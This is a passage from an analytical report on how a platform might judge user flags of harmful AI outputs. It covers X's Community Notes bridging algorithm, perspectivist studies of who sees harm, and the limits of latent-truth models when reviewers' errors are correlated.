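On the fourth view, a platform should uphold a flag when reviewers who usually disagree with one another agree that it is right, an idea researchers call *bridging*. An expert panel settles a flag only for people who trust the panel. When reviewers who usually disagree support the same flag, group loyalty is a less likely explanation for their votes.

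The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The volunteers don't have to state their politics, because X's software uses their past ratings to identify who tends to disagree with whom.

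### The scoring model

The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper written partly by X's own staff, describe how it predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Overall mean: how favourable ratings are in general |
| i_u | Rater leniency: how readily this person calls notes helpful |
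| i_n | Note quality: how helpful people find this note beyond what the other terms explain |
| f_u × f_n | The rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint |

Viewpoints are positions on a single line, with positive numbers on one side and negative numbers on the other. On X, the line roughly matches left and right in politics. The product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's viewpoint is positive when both are on the same side, so the model predicts that people will like notes from their own side.

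The software picks the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. Suppose that only left-leaning raters like a note. Placing the note on the left fits those ratings without a high quality score, i_n. If both sides like the note, only a high i_n fits, because any position on the line that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the system under its original name, notes that a high quality score therefore requires helpful ratings from people with diverse viewpoints.

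Two penalties make the model more cautious. It adds 0.15 times the square of μ, of each i_u and of each i_n to the total error, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. As Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains, the model therefore prefers to attribute support to viewpoint where it can. The heavier penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. It works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that contain nothing in its favour:

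i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is their average after subtracting the overall mean, leniency and viewpoint terms.

To appear publicly, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, sometimes more, and applies several other checks. A note with a very low score gets the status "not helpful", and notes in between stay at "needs more ratings". X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change during its first two weeks.

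### Two flags with the same share of yes votes

We can apply the model to two invented harm flags. The same 50 reviewers judge both, 40 with a viewpoint of +0.5 and 10 with a viewpoint of −0.5. We assume that the overall mean plus each reviewer's leniency equals 0.2, and that the penalties are as strong as X's.

| | Yes votes from the 40 | Yes votes from the 10 | Share of yes votes | Quality i_n | Viewpoint f_n | Upheld? |
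|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided flag | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.89 | No |
| Two-sided flag | 32 | 8 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.13 | Yes |

With the reviewers' own values fixed, scoring a flag means fitting a line to its votes, with the reviewer's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the vote minus 0.2 on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the flag's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero, the neutral point between the sides, is the flag's quality. For the one-sided flag, the line runs from −0.2 on the smaller side to 0.8 on the larger side, so its height at the neutral point is 0.3. For the two-sided flag, the line is flat at 0.6. The penalties then lower these heights to 0.28 and 0.48.

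Before the penalties, the quality score here is the average of the two sides' yes rates, minus 0.2. Each side counts equally, however many of its members take part. A group that sends 400 people to support the one-sided flag can't lift it over the threshold, because the height in the middle would still be 0.3.

### The record on X

Published notes have done well when outsiders have checked their accuracy. In a 2024 *JAMA* study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, according to Laprevotte. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the share that was entirely accurate as 97%. Vaccines are a favourable subject, though, because note writers can link to authoritative sources. A high accuracy rate also doesn't show how much the bridging rule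 contributed, because many of the notes it held back may have been accurate too.

*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects, using 19,042 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. A public note appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Some notes in the second group may have been justified, since 37.4% of them added context or corrected a detail without disputing the post's main claim. Grok's verdicts aren't gold labels, but these rates suggest that the system is much better at avoiding unwarranted notes than at finding misleading posts. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a study in which most false claims about the US midterm elections got no note.

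Most notes never receive a verdict. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% "not helpful" and 88.1% neither, according to Selvam and colleagues. In Laprevotte's more recent data, X published 91,670 of 857,256 notes, or 10.7%. Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and Laprevotte cites earlier research in which about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by then.

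A shortage of ratings explains much of this. Miller and colleagues found that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be published, and that 54% of the undecided notes have fewer. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that passed every check in X's core model except the quality threshold. About a third of them would have met the threshold too if they had received more ratings like their existing ones, but often no more came.

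In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When they instead simulated 20,000 notes with an average of about 92 ratings each, spread as unevenly as on X, it held back more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition they tried. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. These results are hard to reconcile with the medical professionals' findings, but real notes may differ from simulated ones, and X has safeguards beyond the core model.

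Raters can manipulate the system to suppress notes or to promote them. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, hostile raters making up 5% to 20% of all raters could block the helpful notes they targeted. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to vote against a note, which lost its "helpful" status about a day later. Selvam and colleagues showed that a coordinated group could also fake agreement across viewpoints. X now compares a note's score with a second score based only on ratings that X requested from contributors.

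### Loosening the rule

Laprevotte proposes a way to publish more notes without waiting for so many ratings. The rule compares a new note with X's published notes, using eight measures of how much support, opposition and attention a note got from each side. To qualify, a new note must be at least as strong as five published notes on all eight measures, and it must still qualify after one more hostile rating. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may be at least as strong as it on every measure.

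On past data, the rule added 35,945 notes to those X had published. Laprevotte judged their quality using ratings from contributors whom X had shown notes at random. These raters found the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X's system had published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. But five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targeted notes published, up from 4.0%. A new harm platform would also have no earlier decisions to compare with, so it would need another way to decide its first few hundred flags.

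### AI-written notes and other platforms

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, and human volunteers still rate them. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the published notes in June 2026 and used only 22% of the ratings. DiResta, a researcher who built a competing AI writer, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. X therefore writes many of the notes its volunteers rate.

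Bridging has come closest to judging AI outputs in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all called the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones, by about ten percentage points in the centre and less towards the extremes. But X published 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI usually submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

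The raters in these studies judged whether an AI's output was helpful to readers, not whether it was harmful. According to Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, X used to ask volunteers to classify posts as posing "considerable harm" or "little harm", but removed the question in 2024.

Other companies have copied the idea. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and adopted X's algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube have similar features. Meta's *Community Notes* says that people who have disagreed in the past must agree before a note appears, and lists 16 Latin American countries where tests are starting. Meta has published about 6% of proposed notes, an even smaller share than X has.

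### Votes and viewpoints on a harm platform

None of our 1,000 flags could pass X's test, because each has only three votes and the test requires at least four favourable ratings from each side. Under the worked example's assumptions, a flag that everyone supports also needs nine votes to reach the quality threshold of 0.40, and one with 80% support on both sides needs 18. If the platform ran X's code unchanged, it could also trust the results too much, because the penalty depends on the average number of ratings per item. With three votes per flag, the penalty would be equivalent to about half an extra vote instead of nine, and would hardly protect against chance results.

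Often only the submitter has seen a chatbot's harmful answer, whereas a misleading post may have a million readers, some of whom rate notes. The platform would therefore have to assign reviewers to supply the missing votes. That costs more, but it lets the platform pick equal numbers from each side and makes it harder for a group to choose which flags it votes on.

To apply this rule, the platform must know what the sides are. In a large volunteer pool, most pairs of reviewers have no flags in common, so the platform can learn almost nothing from the votes about who disagrees with whom. Even the first Birdwatch data, with an average of 21 ratings per rater, gave noisy estimates. The platform could have every reviewer judge the same 50 flags first, which would give the model some overlap to learn from.

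Raters may also be divided along more than one line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two lines of division. The second line improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, and a third added little. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The two-line model also gives these divisive notes low quality scores, so adding a second line wouldn't by itself get them published.

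X's designers have reasons for keeping to one line. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more lines might bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes or a certain writing style. That risk seems greater for harm flags, where nobody has yet established what the main division is. Reviewers might divide by politics, religion, age, or whether they have experienced the kind of harm in question. Agreement between left and right would be weak evidence about a flag on eating disorders if the real disagreement is between people who have had an eating disorder and people who haven't.

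### A harm that only one group recognises

Suppose a chatbot repeats an insult that only speakers of a minority language understand. The 40 reviewers who speak the language all uphold the flag, and the 10 who don't speak it see nothing wrong and reject it. If language is the main division in the data, these votes match those of the one-sided flag in our worked example. The flag scores 0.28 and the platform doesn't uphold it, although a simple majority vote would have. The model can't distinguish a group that knows something from one that is merely loyal, because both produce the same pattern of votes.

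These reviewers could also lose influence if such cases recur. Truong and colleagues describe how X's algorithm filters out raters whose ratings often differ from the final verdicts. This helps against careless or hostile raters, but it could also filter out a reviewer who keeps reporting a harm that outsiders don't recognise, because the pattern of disagreement is much the same.

Small groups also have fewer people to vote. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, and of the languages they compared, only Hindi stayed below the worldwide rate. So the main problem for Greek notes was a shortage of raters, which recruitment could fix. But recruiting more speakers of the minority language wouldn't help with the insult, because the missing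 support has to come from people who can't understand it.

The designers accept such losses. According to *Community Notes by X*, an online essay about the algorithm, they value precision over recall, so they would rather leave many good notes unpublished than publish a few bad ones. Their reason is that a public note on someone's post needs support from readers who might otherwise dismiss it as partisan. Defenders can add that an undecided note hasn't been rejected, and that a reviewer who learns what the insult means may change their mind.

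Requiring agreement across viewpoints suits public accusations, where a mistake hurts somebody and the main aim is trust across groups. It is less suited to an internal list of problems to fix, where a missed harm may continue and a false alarm only wastes some staff time. A harm platform could use bridging to decide which flags to publish as confirmed, and send flags that only one side supports to people who know the language or the subject. It should also publish the number of undecided flags, because readers who see only the confirmed ones might assume the rest were false alarms.

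For our example, suppose that the platform has learned its reviewers' viewpoints and draws 200 of the 1,000 flags at random. It gets 20 new votes on each, ten from either side, for a total of 4,000, which is more than it collected for all 1,000 flags before. Both sides uphold 60 flags and both reject 60, and 80 remain undecided. The platform could publish:

> "We asked reviewers who usually disagree to judge a random sample of 200 of our 1,000 flags. Both sides upheld 30% of them (95% interval: 24% to 36%) and both rejected another 30%. The remaining 40% have no verdict, and some of them may report real harms that only one group of reviewers can recognise."

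## Fifth view: judgments of harm follow values, so report who sees harm

The fifth view is that when reviewers disagree about a flag, the platform should report the split. Some disagreement about harm comes from people's values, so more careful reviewing won't remove it, and readers learn something from seeing who found an output harmful and who didn't. In the other views, a flag that splits reviewers gets a middling probability from a latent-truth model, lowers the agreement coefficient, goes to an expert, or stays undecided under a bridging rule.

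The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, "Truth Is a Lie", among its sources for the point that a single "ground truth" often hides valid interpretations. Researchers in language technology call this approach *perspectivism*. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the view that disagreement reflects the variety of annotators, the ambiguity of tasks, and context, and that researchers should preserve that disagreement. *Pluralistic alignment* extends the idea from data to AI systems. It holds that these systems should understand conflicting human values and let people steer them towards different values.

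### Disagreement without a mistake

Reviewers can agree on the facts and still disagree about harm, as with ChatGPT's answer about the very low-calorie diet. In one request from Li and colleagues' study, an AI assistant is asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. One reviewer puts the safety of a few vulnerable people first and calls a plain answer harmful, while another gives more weight to the autonomy of the many adults with a good reason to ask. People can disagree in the same way about dignity and offence, since some see harm in an insult itself and others only in its consequences.

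This argument requires only that some of the disagreement come from values. It is compatible with reviewers making plain mistakes, and with some values being better than others. Someone can believe that the first reviewer is right and still accept that no log file or experiment would prove it to the second. If values do cause some of the disagreement, people's verdicts should show some regular patterns, although a shared misconception could also produce them.

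### Three studies of who sees harm

Li and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful), imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. The researchers selected mostly borderline requests from 62,612 variants that an AI model had written from existing test requests. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

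For the DIVE dataset, Rastogi and colleagues had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24), partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier reviewers. The table gives the probability that someone from the first group chose a higher score than someone from the second, where 0.50 means no difference.

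| Comparison | How harmful do you find it? | How harmful would others find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black against White reviewers | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 against 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are small, but they can matter more for particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five reviewers from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the first five would call unsafe and the others safe. For Black, Latinx and South Asian reviewers, they found 24 to 28 such images per group among the 450 that concerned bias, or about 5% to 6%. A platform that used five reviewers from outside the group would probably miss those images.

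Both studies follow earlier work on chatbots, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In that work, 123 Americans rated 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and 173 people in India and the United States rated parts of a set of 990. In the smaller set, the crowd's majority and a safety expert disagreed on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A diverse crowd therefore doesn't necessarily find more harm than experts do.

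In DIVE, reviewers trained in safety policy often judged images about bias safe when the diverse crowd found them harmful. But Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each crowd member's two scores, which makes the crowd look stricter. They also had no demographic data on the trained reviewers, so they couldn't tell whether the difference came from policy training or from background.

### How much depends on the item, the person and the group

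In Li and colleagues' data, measured features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or danger to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Reviewers' traits explained 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits, such as political views together with experience of online abuse. The rest came from unmeasured features of the requests, other differences between people, and chance.

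Individual differences seem to matter a good deal. Li and colleagues gave the AI model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the crowd's average ratings instead. Some of that improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores, which isn't the same as learning their values.

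Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each judgment into three parts:

judgment = baseline for the item + shift for the reviewer's group + individual remainder

They then measured how much of the disagreement about an item was associated with group membership. No single trait, such as gender or age, explained more than 1.7% of it in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness) or 6.2% in D3CODE (comments rated by people in many countries). Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than people from different groups.

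Even such small percentages can correspond to sizeable gaps between groups. If two groups of equal size judge a flag and half of all votes are yes, the share of variation that group membership explains is the square of the gap between their yes rates. A share of 1.7% then corresponds to a gap of 13 percentage points, and 6.2% to a gap of 25. Knowing someone's group barely helps predict their vote, but a platform can still measure the difference between two groups if it asks enough people, because individual differences tend to average out. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues gave AI models reviewers' demographic details, predictions of group and population averages improved, but predictions for individuals hardly did.

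An apparent group difference can also come from a few people. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), the paper that introduced POPQUORN, reported effects of race and age among 262 raters, who each judged about 50 comments. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the data with a model that allowed each rater to be generally strict or lenient. No demographic trait then had a clear effect of its own, and they found the same in a dataset on hate speech. If a small group happens to include three very strict people, a model that ignores who cast each vote counts their roughly 150 votes as independent evidence about the group.

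Most of the remaining variation in Maurer and colleagues' analysis came from the text and from particular combinations of text and reader. In POPQUORN, for instance, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that group effects seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own identity, as when gay and lesbian raters judge homophobic comments. The size of each share also depends on the task. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in judgments about sexist tweets to the tweets themselves, though it does not estimate a separate share for individual raters.

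This suggests that a harm platform should choose a breakdown that suits each flag. Maurer and colleagues recommend having many women of different backgrounds judge texts that contain slurs against women. Breaking down every flag by age and gender would mostly show small gaps and noise.

### A crowd that disagreed about bias

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, studied which problems the public wants investigated. They gave AI agents invented identities that differed in race, gender identity or politics, and had them make everyday choices, such as whether to book a childcare place online or by text message. In 506 cases, the choices differed significantly between groups. Then 500 American adults compared pairs drawn from 306 of those cases and chose the one in each pair that more deserved a review for bias.

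Participants made 8,010 choices. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even so, their combined choices put 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, whereas random choices would have put about 17 in the two groups combined. Both cases in a pair could deserve a review, so the low agreement rate doesn't mean that people can't agree about harm.

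The participants' explanations are more useful for the fifth view. In one case, female characters were more likely than male characters to sound an alarm when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI portrayed women as fearful, while another found the behaviour realistic. In another case, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and participants ranked this 276th of 306. Alexander and colleagues conclude that crowd audits should keep dissenting interpretations alongside the rankings and deliberately include the communities portrayed.

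Their results also count against treating every minority opinion as a valuable perspective. Eight participants defended the agents' behaviour with stereotypes. One wrote that men are normally more "handsoff" with children. This claim about how men behave may be false, but a breakdown of votes would just count the participant as one more person who saw no harm.

### WeAudit

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process from finding a harm to checking the report. They asked 45 students at an American university to look for harmful patterns in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The students worked alone for 40 minutes, then had three weeks to discuss the results in an online forum. They could compare the images from two prompts side by side, and about three-quarters of their reports relied on such comparisons. For example, a student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong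 with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

The students filed 164 reports. The form had questions about what they had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. They could also tick a box if the report was relevant to their own identity or to people they knew.

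Deng and colleagues then recruited 84 people online to verify the reports. On average, 80% of verifiers endorsed a report, but they were asked whether they could understand why the reporter found the AI's behaviour harmful, not whether they agreed. Someone who thought a complaint was exaggerated could honestly say yes, so the 80% isn't an estimate of flag precision.

Reports usually got low endorsement because verifiers couldn't follow what the student had written, not because of a clash of values. A platform that counted all low-scoring reports as contested would be wrong about most of them. It could return unclear reports to their submitters and ask for a better explanation.

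In a few other cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most verifiers said they didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from students in marginalised groups that had few members among the verifiers, though they didn't test this. The research team may also have understood more because its members study such harms. Whatever the cause, a majority rule would have discarded reports that informed readers understood.

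Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry looked at the results, and one worried that combining votes would further marginalise minority voices. Several of them thought the forum would help, because people there gave reasons for disagreeing. One student, for instance, answered a report about pictures of angry people by pointing out that the men and women had very similar expressions. The forum drew only 62 comments, on 43 of the 164 reports, so a platform would probably have to ask its reviewers for reasons instead of waiting for them to comment.

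### What to publish about a divided flag

Deng and colleagues mention research in which disabled people criticised image generators for showing them as sad, lonely and usually in wheelchairs. Suppose a user flags such images, and the platform asks ten disabled reviewers and ten others whether the images are harmful. Nine of the disabled reviewers and two of the others say yes. The pooled result is 11 out of 20, or 55%, which looks like a close call. A different flag could also get 55% with six yes votes from one group and five from the other.

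The simplest remedy is to publish the *spread of verdicts*, 11 yes and 9 no, instead of the word "upheld". Readers can then see that reviewers disagreed, but not that disabled reviewers were more likely to see harm. *Results by group* show that 90% of the disabled reviewers saw harm (95% interval: 60% to 98%), compared with 20% of the others (6% to 51%). The intervals are wide because each group has only ten people, but they don't overlap.

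The platform can also keep a *separate count of contested flags*. It can't tell from the votes alone whether a flag is contested, because the nine people who saw no harm may not have noticed that every image used the same stereotype. The platform could point this out and ask them again. If they still see no harm because they think only insults or discrimination count as harm, the flag is contested.

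If the platform needs a single verdict, it can report the verdict of a *stated jury*. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as jury learning, in which an AI model learns how individual reviewers vote and its users decide who sits on the jury. With six disabled members and six others, we would expect 55% of the jury to vote "harm". With nine disabled members and three others, we would expect 73%. A jury that mirrored a public in which one person in five is disabled would give 34%, so the flag would fail. A simple majority vote also reflects a jury, whoever happened to review the flag, but nobody reports its makeup.

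The accuracy of predicted votes depends on the model that makes them. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small AI model to rate images from the viewpoint of particular demographic groups, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.23 with those of real group members. Larger models might do better, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer's own past ratings help. *Beyond Demographics* points out that the jury-learning study didn't check whether demographic details improved predictions beyond knowing which individual was voting. For an important flag, a platform would be safer asking real people.

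### Small groups and stereotypes

Breaking ratings down by demographic group quickly leaves too few raters in each group. DIVE has about 32 ratings per image, so with 30 groups, each group has about one rating per image. The data can show that young Black reviewers agree with one another more than with outsiders across many images, but not what young Black women think of any particular image.

Searching many breakdowns also produces false patterns. If 1,000 flags each had ten reviewers from each of two groups, and everyone voted by tossing a coin, about three flags would show a gap at least as large as nine votes to two. Defenders of breakdowns reply that the platform can choose the relevant group before it sees the votes, such as disabled reviewers for images of disability. It can also combine flags on the same subject, and withhold results for groups with fewer than, say, ten people.

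Another worry is that a breakdown encourages readers to treat a group as if it had one opinion. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) gives this worry some support, citing an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. Li and colleagues warn that findings like theirs could help someone profile or stereotype people.

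Perspectivists can answer that a pooled figure is biased too, because it favours whichever group supplied the most reviewers. They can also publish how much the groups overlap, since "53% of women and 47% of men saw harm" is much harder to turn into a stereotype than "women see harm where men don't". A platform may not need demographic groups at all if it can sort people by their past votes or their experience of the harm in question.

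### Privacy

To report results by disability, religion or sexual orientation, the platform has to ask reviewers for this information, and a leak could hurt the people the platform meant to include. Many reviewers are willing to answer. More than 95% of POPQUORN's participants completed its demographic questionnaire, but they were in a research study, and someone who has just reported a company's product may be more cautious.

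WeAudit's tick box is a modest alternative that records whether a report concerns the submitter's own identity, but not what that identity is. Past votes could also replace some of the personal data. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that a model could predict people's toxicity ratings well without direct demographic data. However, the model made up for much of the missing information by inferring demographics from survey answers. Deleting demographic data therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, because the remaining answers may reveal it.

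### Platforms still have to decide

An AI company must either change the model's behaviour or leave it alone, and knowing that 90% of one group and 20% of another see harm doesn't settle which. Critics fear that a company could publish an elaborate breakdown instead of acting. Defenders reply that a breakdown can suggest solutions that a single verdict would hide. For example, the company could vary how the image generator portrays disabled people, which would meet the complaint with little downside for anyone else. Where no such compromise exists, someone has to choose whose judgment counts, and stating the jury's makeup at least lets outsiders object to the choice.

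This reply works better for decisions a company can leave to each user, such as how much swearing they see, than for decisions that affect everyone, such as whether a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon.

### Perspective or careless work?

In practice, perspectivists don't treat every verdict as a legitimate perspective, which would leave a platform no reason to remove reviewers who don't read the flags. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 American raters, including some who worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. But removing people for giving identical labels could also remove a person who sincerely thinks that rude chatbots harm nobody. Aroyo and colleagues admit that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from error, poor task design and poor items.

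Some checks don't depend on values. Li and colleagues hid instructions among the requests, such as "give a rating between 40 and 60", and excluded the eight people who failed to follow at least one. They also included a few clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, which the remaining participants rated 92 and 7 on average, so these participants had evidently understood the scale. These checks catch people who ignore the task, but not a careful reviewer who misses one line in a long conversation.

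A group can also appear to have its own perspective because of which items its members happened to receive. In the hate-speech data, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters gave lower ratings to texts with many misspellings and slang words. They then found that a disproportionate number of Hindu raters had happened to receive such texts. A platform can reduce this risk by having every group judge the same random sample of flags.

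Suppose our platform draws 200 of its 1,000 flags at random. A hundred women and a hundred men judge 20 flags each and write a short reason for each vote, so every flag gets ten votes from each group. Sixty flags get at least 16 of 20 votes to uphold, another 60 get at most four, and the remaining 80 are divided. Staff read the reasons and conclude that 50 of the divided flags are contested and the other 30 are unclear or were misread. Women vote to uphold 53% of the time and men 47%.

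If the platform treated the 4,000 votes as coming from 4,000 people, the interval for that gap would run from 3 to 9 points. But each person cast 20 votes. If a tenth of the variation in votes comes from how strict people are in general, the interval widens to between 1 and 11 points. The platform could publish:

> "We asked ten women and ten men to judge each of 200 randomly chosen flags. For 30% of the flags, at least 16 of the 20 reviewers saw harm, and for another 30%, at most four did. We classify 25% of the flags as contested (95% interval: 19% to 31%), because reviewers who understood them applied different standards of harm. The remaining 15% were unclear or misread. Women saw harm slightly more often than men (53% versus 47%; 95% interval for the gap: 1 to 11 points), but opinions varied widely within both groups."

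## Do reviewers make their mistakes independently?

The first view's estimate that half of our 1,000 flags are right assumes conditional independence. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, a latent-truth model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. We can't detect this problem in our example, because very different assumptions about the reviewers predict exactly the same table.

### The copying account

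Suppose that reviewers have no idea which flags are right and simply toss coins. On 64% of flags, each reviewer tosses a separate coin, and a quarter of those flags get unanimous votes by luck. On the other 36%, the second and third reviewers copy the first verdict they see, so all of those flags are unanimous. The total share of unanimous flags is

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52

which is the share in our example. The rest of the table matches too. The 360 copied flags should split into 180 with three yes votes and 180 with none. The other 640 should give 80, 240, 240 and 80 flags with three, two, one and no yes votes. Together that makes 260, 240, 240 and 260. We can call this the *copying account*. If it is true, the votes say nothing about harm, and flag precision could be anything from 0% to 100%.

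A latent-truth model fitted to these votes would still estimate that reviewers are right 80% of the time. More flags would only narrow the interval around the same wrong figure. Krippendorff's alpha would still be 0.36, but it would measure how much reviewers copy.

Few crowds copy this much while knowing this little, but every row of the next table describes a milder case that also predicts the counts in our example. In each case, half the flags are right, and reviewers copy the first verdict on some flags and judge the others separately.

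| Flags on which reviewers copy | Accuracy of a separate judgment | Majority verdicts that are right | Unanimous flags if nobody could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 52% |
| 10% | 77% | 85% | 47% |
| 20% | 72% | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 65% | 69% | 31% |
| 36% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

### Lessons from medical tests

In a few cases, researchers have fitted a latent-truth model to data for which they also had the true answers. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) gives the results for three hearing tests on 666 people.

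| Hearing test | False alarms, model | False alarms, gold standard | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

The model made all three tests look much better than they were. It also estimated that 54% of the people had impaired hearing, when the true share was 42%.

Spencer's other example is a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates, who answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The first question missed 2% of the graduates who had received such a grade according to the model, but 26% according to the university's records. The likely reason is that people who hid or forgot a bad grade did so on more than one question.

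Spencer explains this optimism with a result that Uebersax published in 1988. The model divides the cases into the two groups that best explain the reviewers' answers, which may not be the groups we care about. In the paracetamol example, it would separate answers that mention a dose from those that don't. Under fairly general conditions, error rates measured against the model's groups can't be higher than those measured against the truth.

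Pepe and Janes, who analysed the hearing data, say in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) that estimates from three tests "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. They want researchers to use knowledge of how the tests work to justify assuming independence.

A fourth named reviewer makes it possible to test the model's fit, but the standard checks are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, the first two of which tended to miss the same patients. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence. They then fitted a model that assumed independence and applied three common checks, which compare each pair of tests' observed rate of agreement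 with the rate the model predicts.

Tests 1 and 2, the dependent pair, showed a misfit in only 10% to 12% of datasets, depending on the check. Tests 3 and 4, which were independent, showed one in 50% to 65%. One of the paper's settings helps explain why. All four tests were 90% accurate on both sick and healthy patients, so independent pairs agreed 82% of the time, while the dependent pair agreed 87% of the time. The model fitted the higher agreement by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. That distorted its other estimates, so it predicted 79% agreement for tests 3 and 4 instead of the actual 82%, and the misfit appeared in that pair.

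Checks of the model's overall fit did better, but they still missed the problem in about a quarter to a third of datasets. Across all settings, the model overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and sometimes by almost 40. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and about 5% with 5,000 patients.

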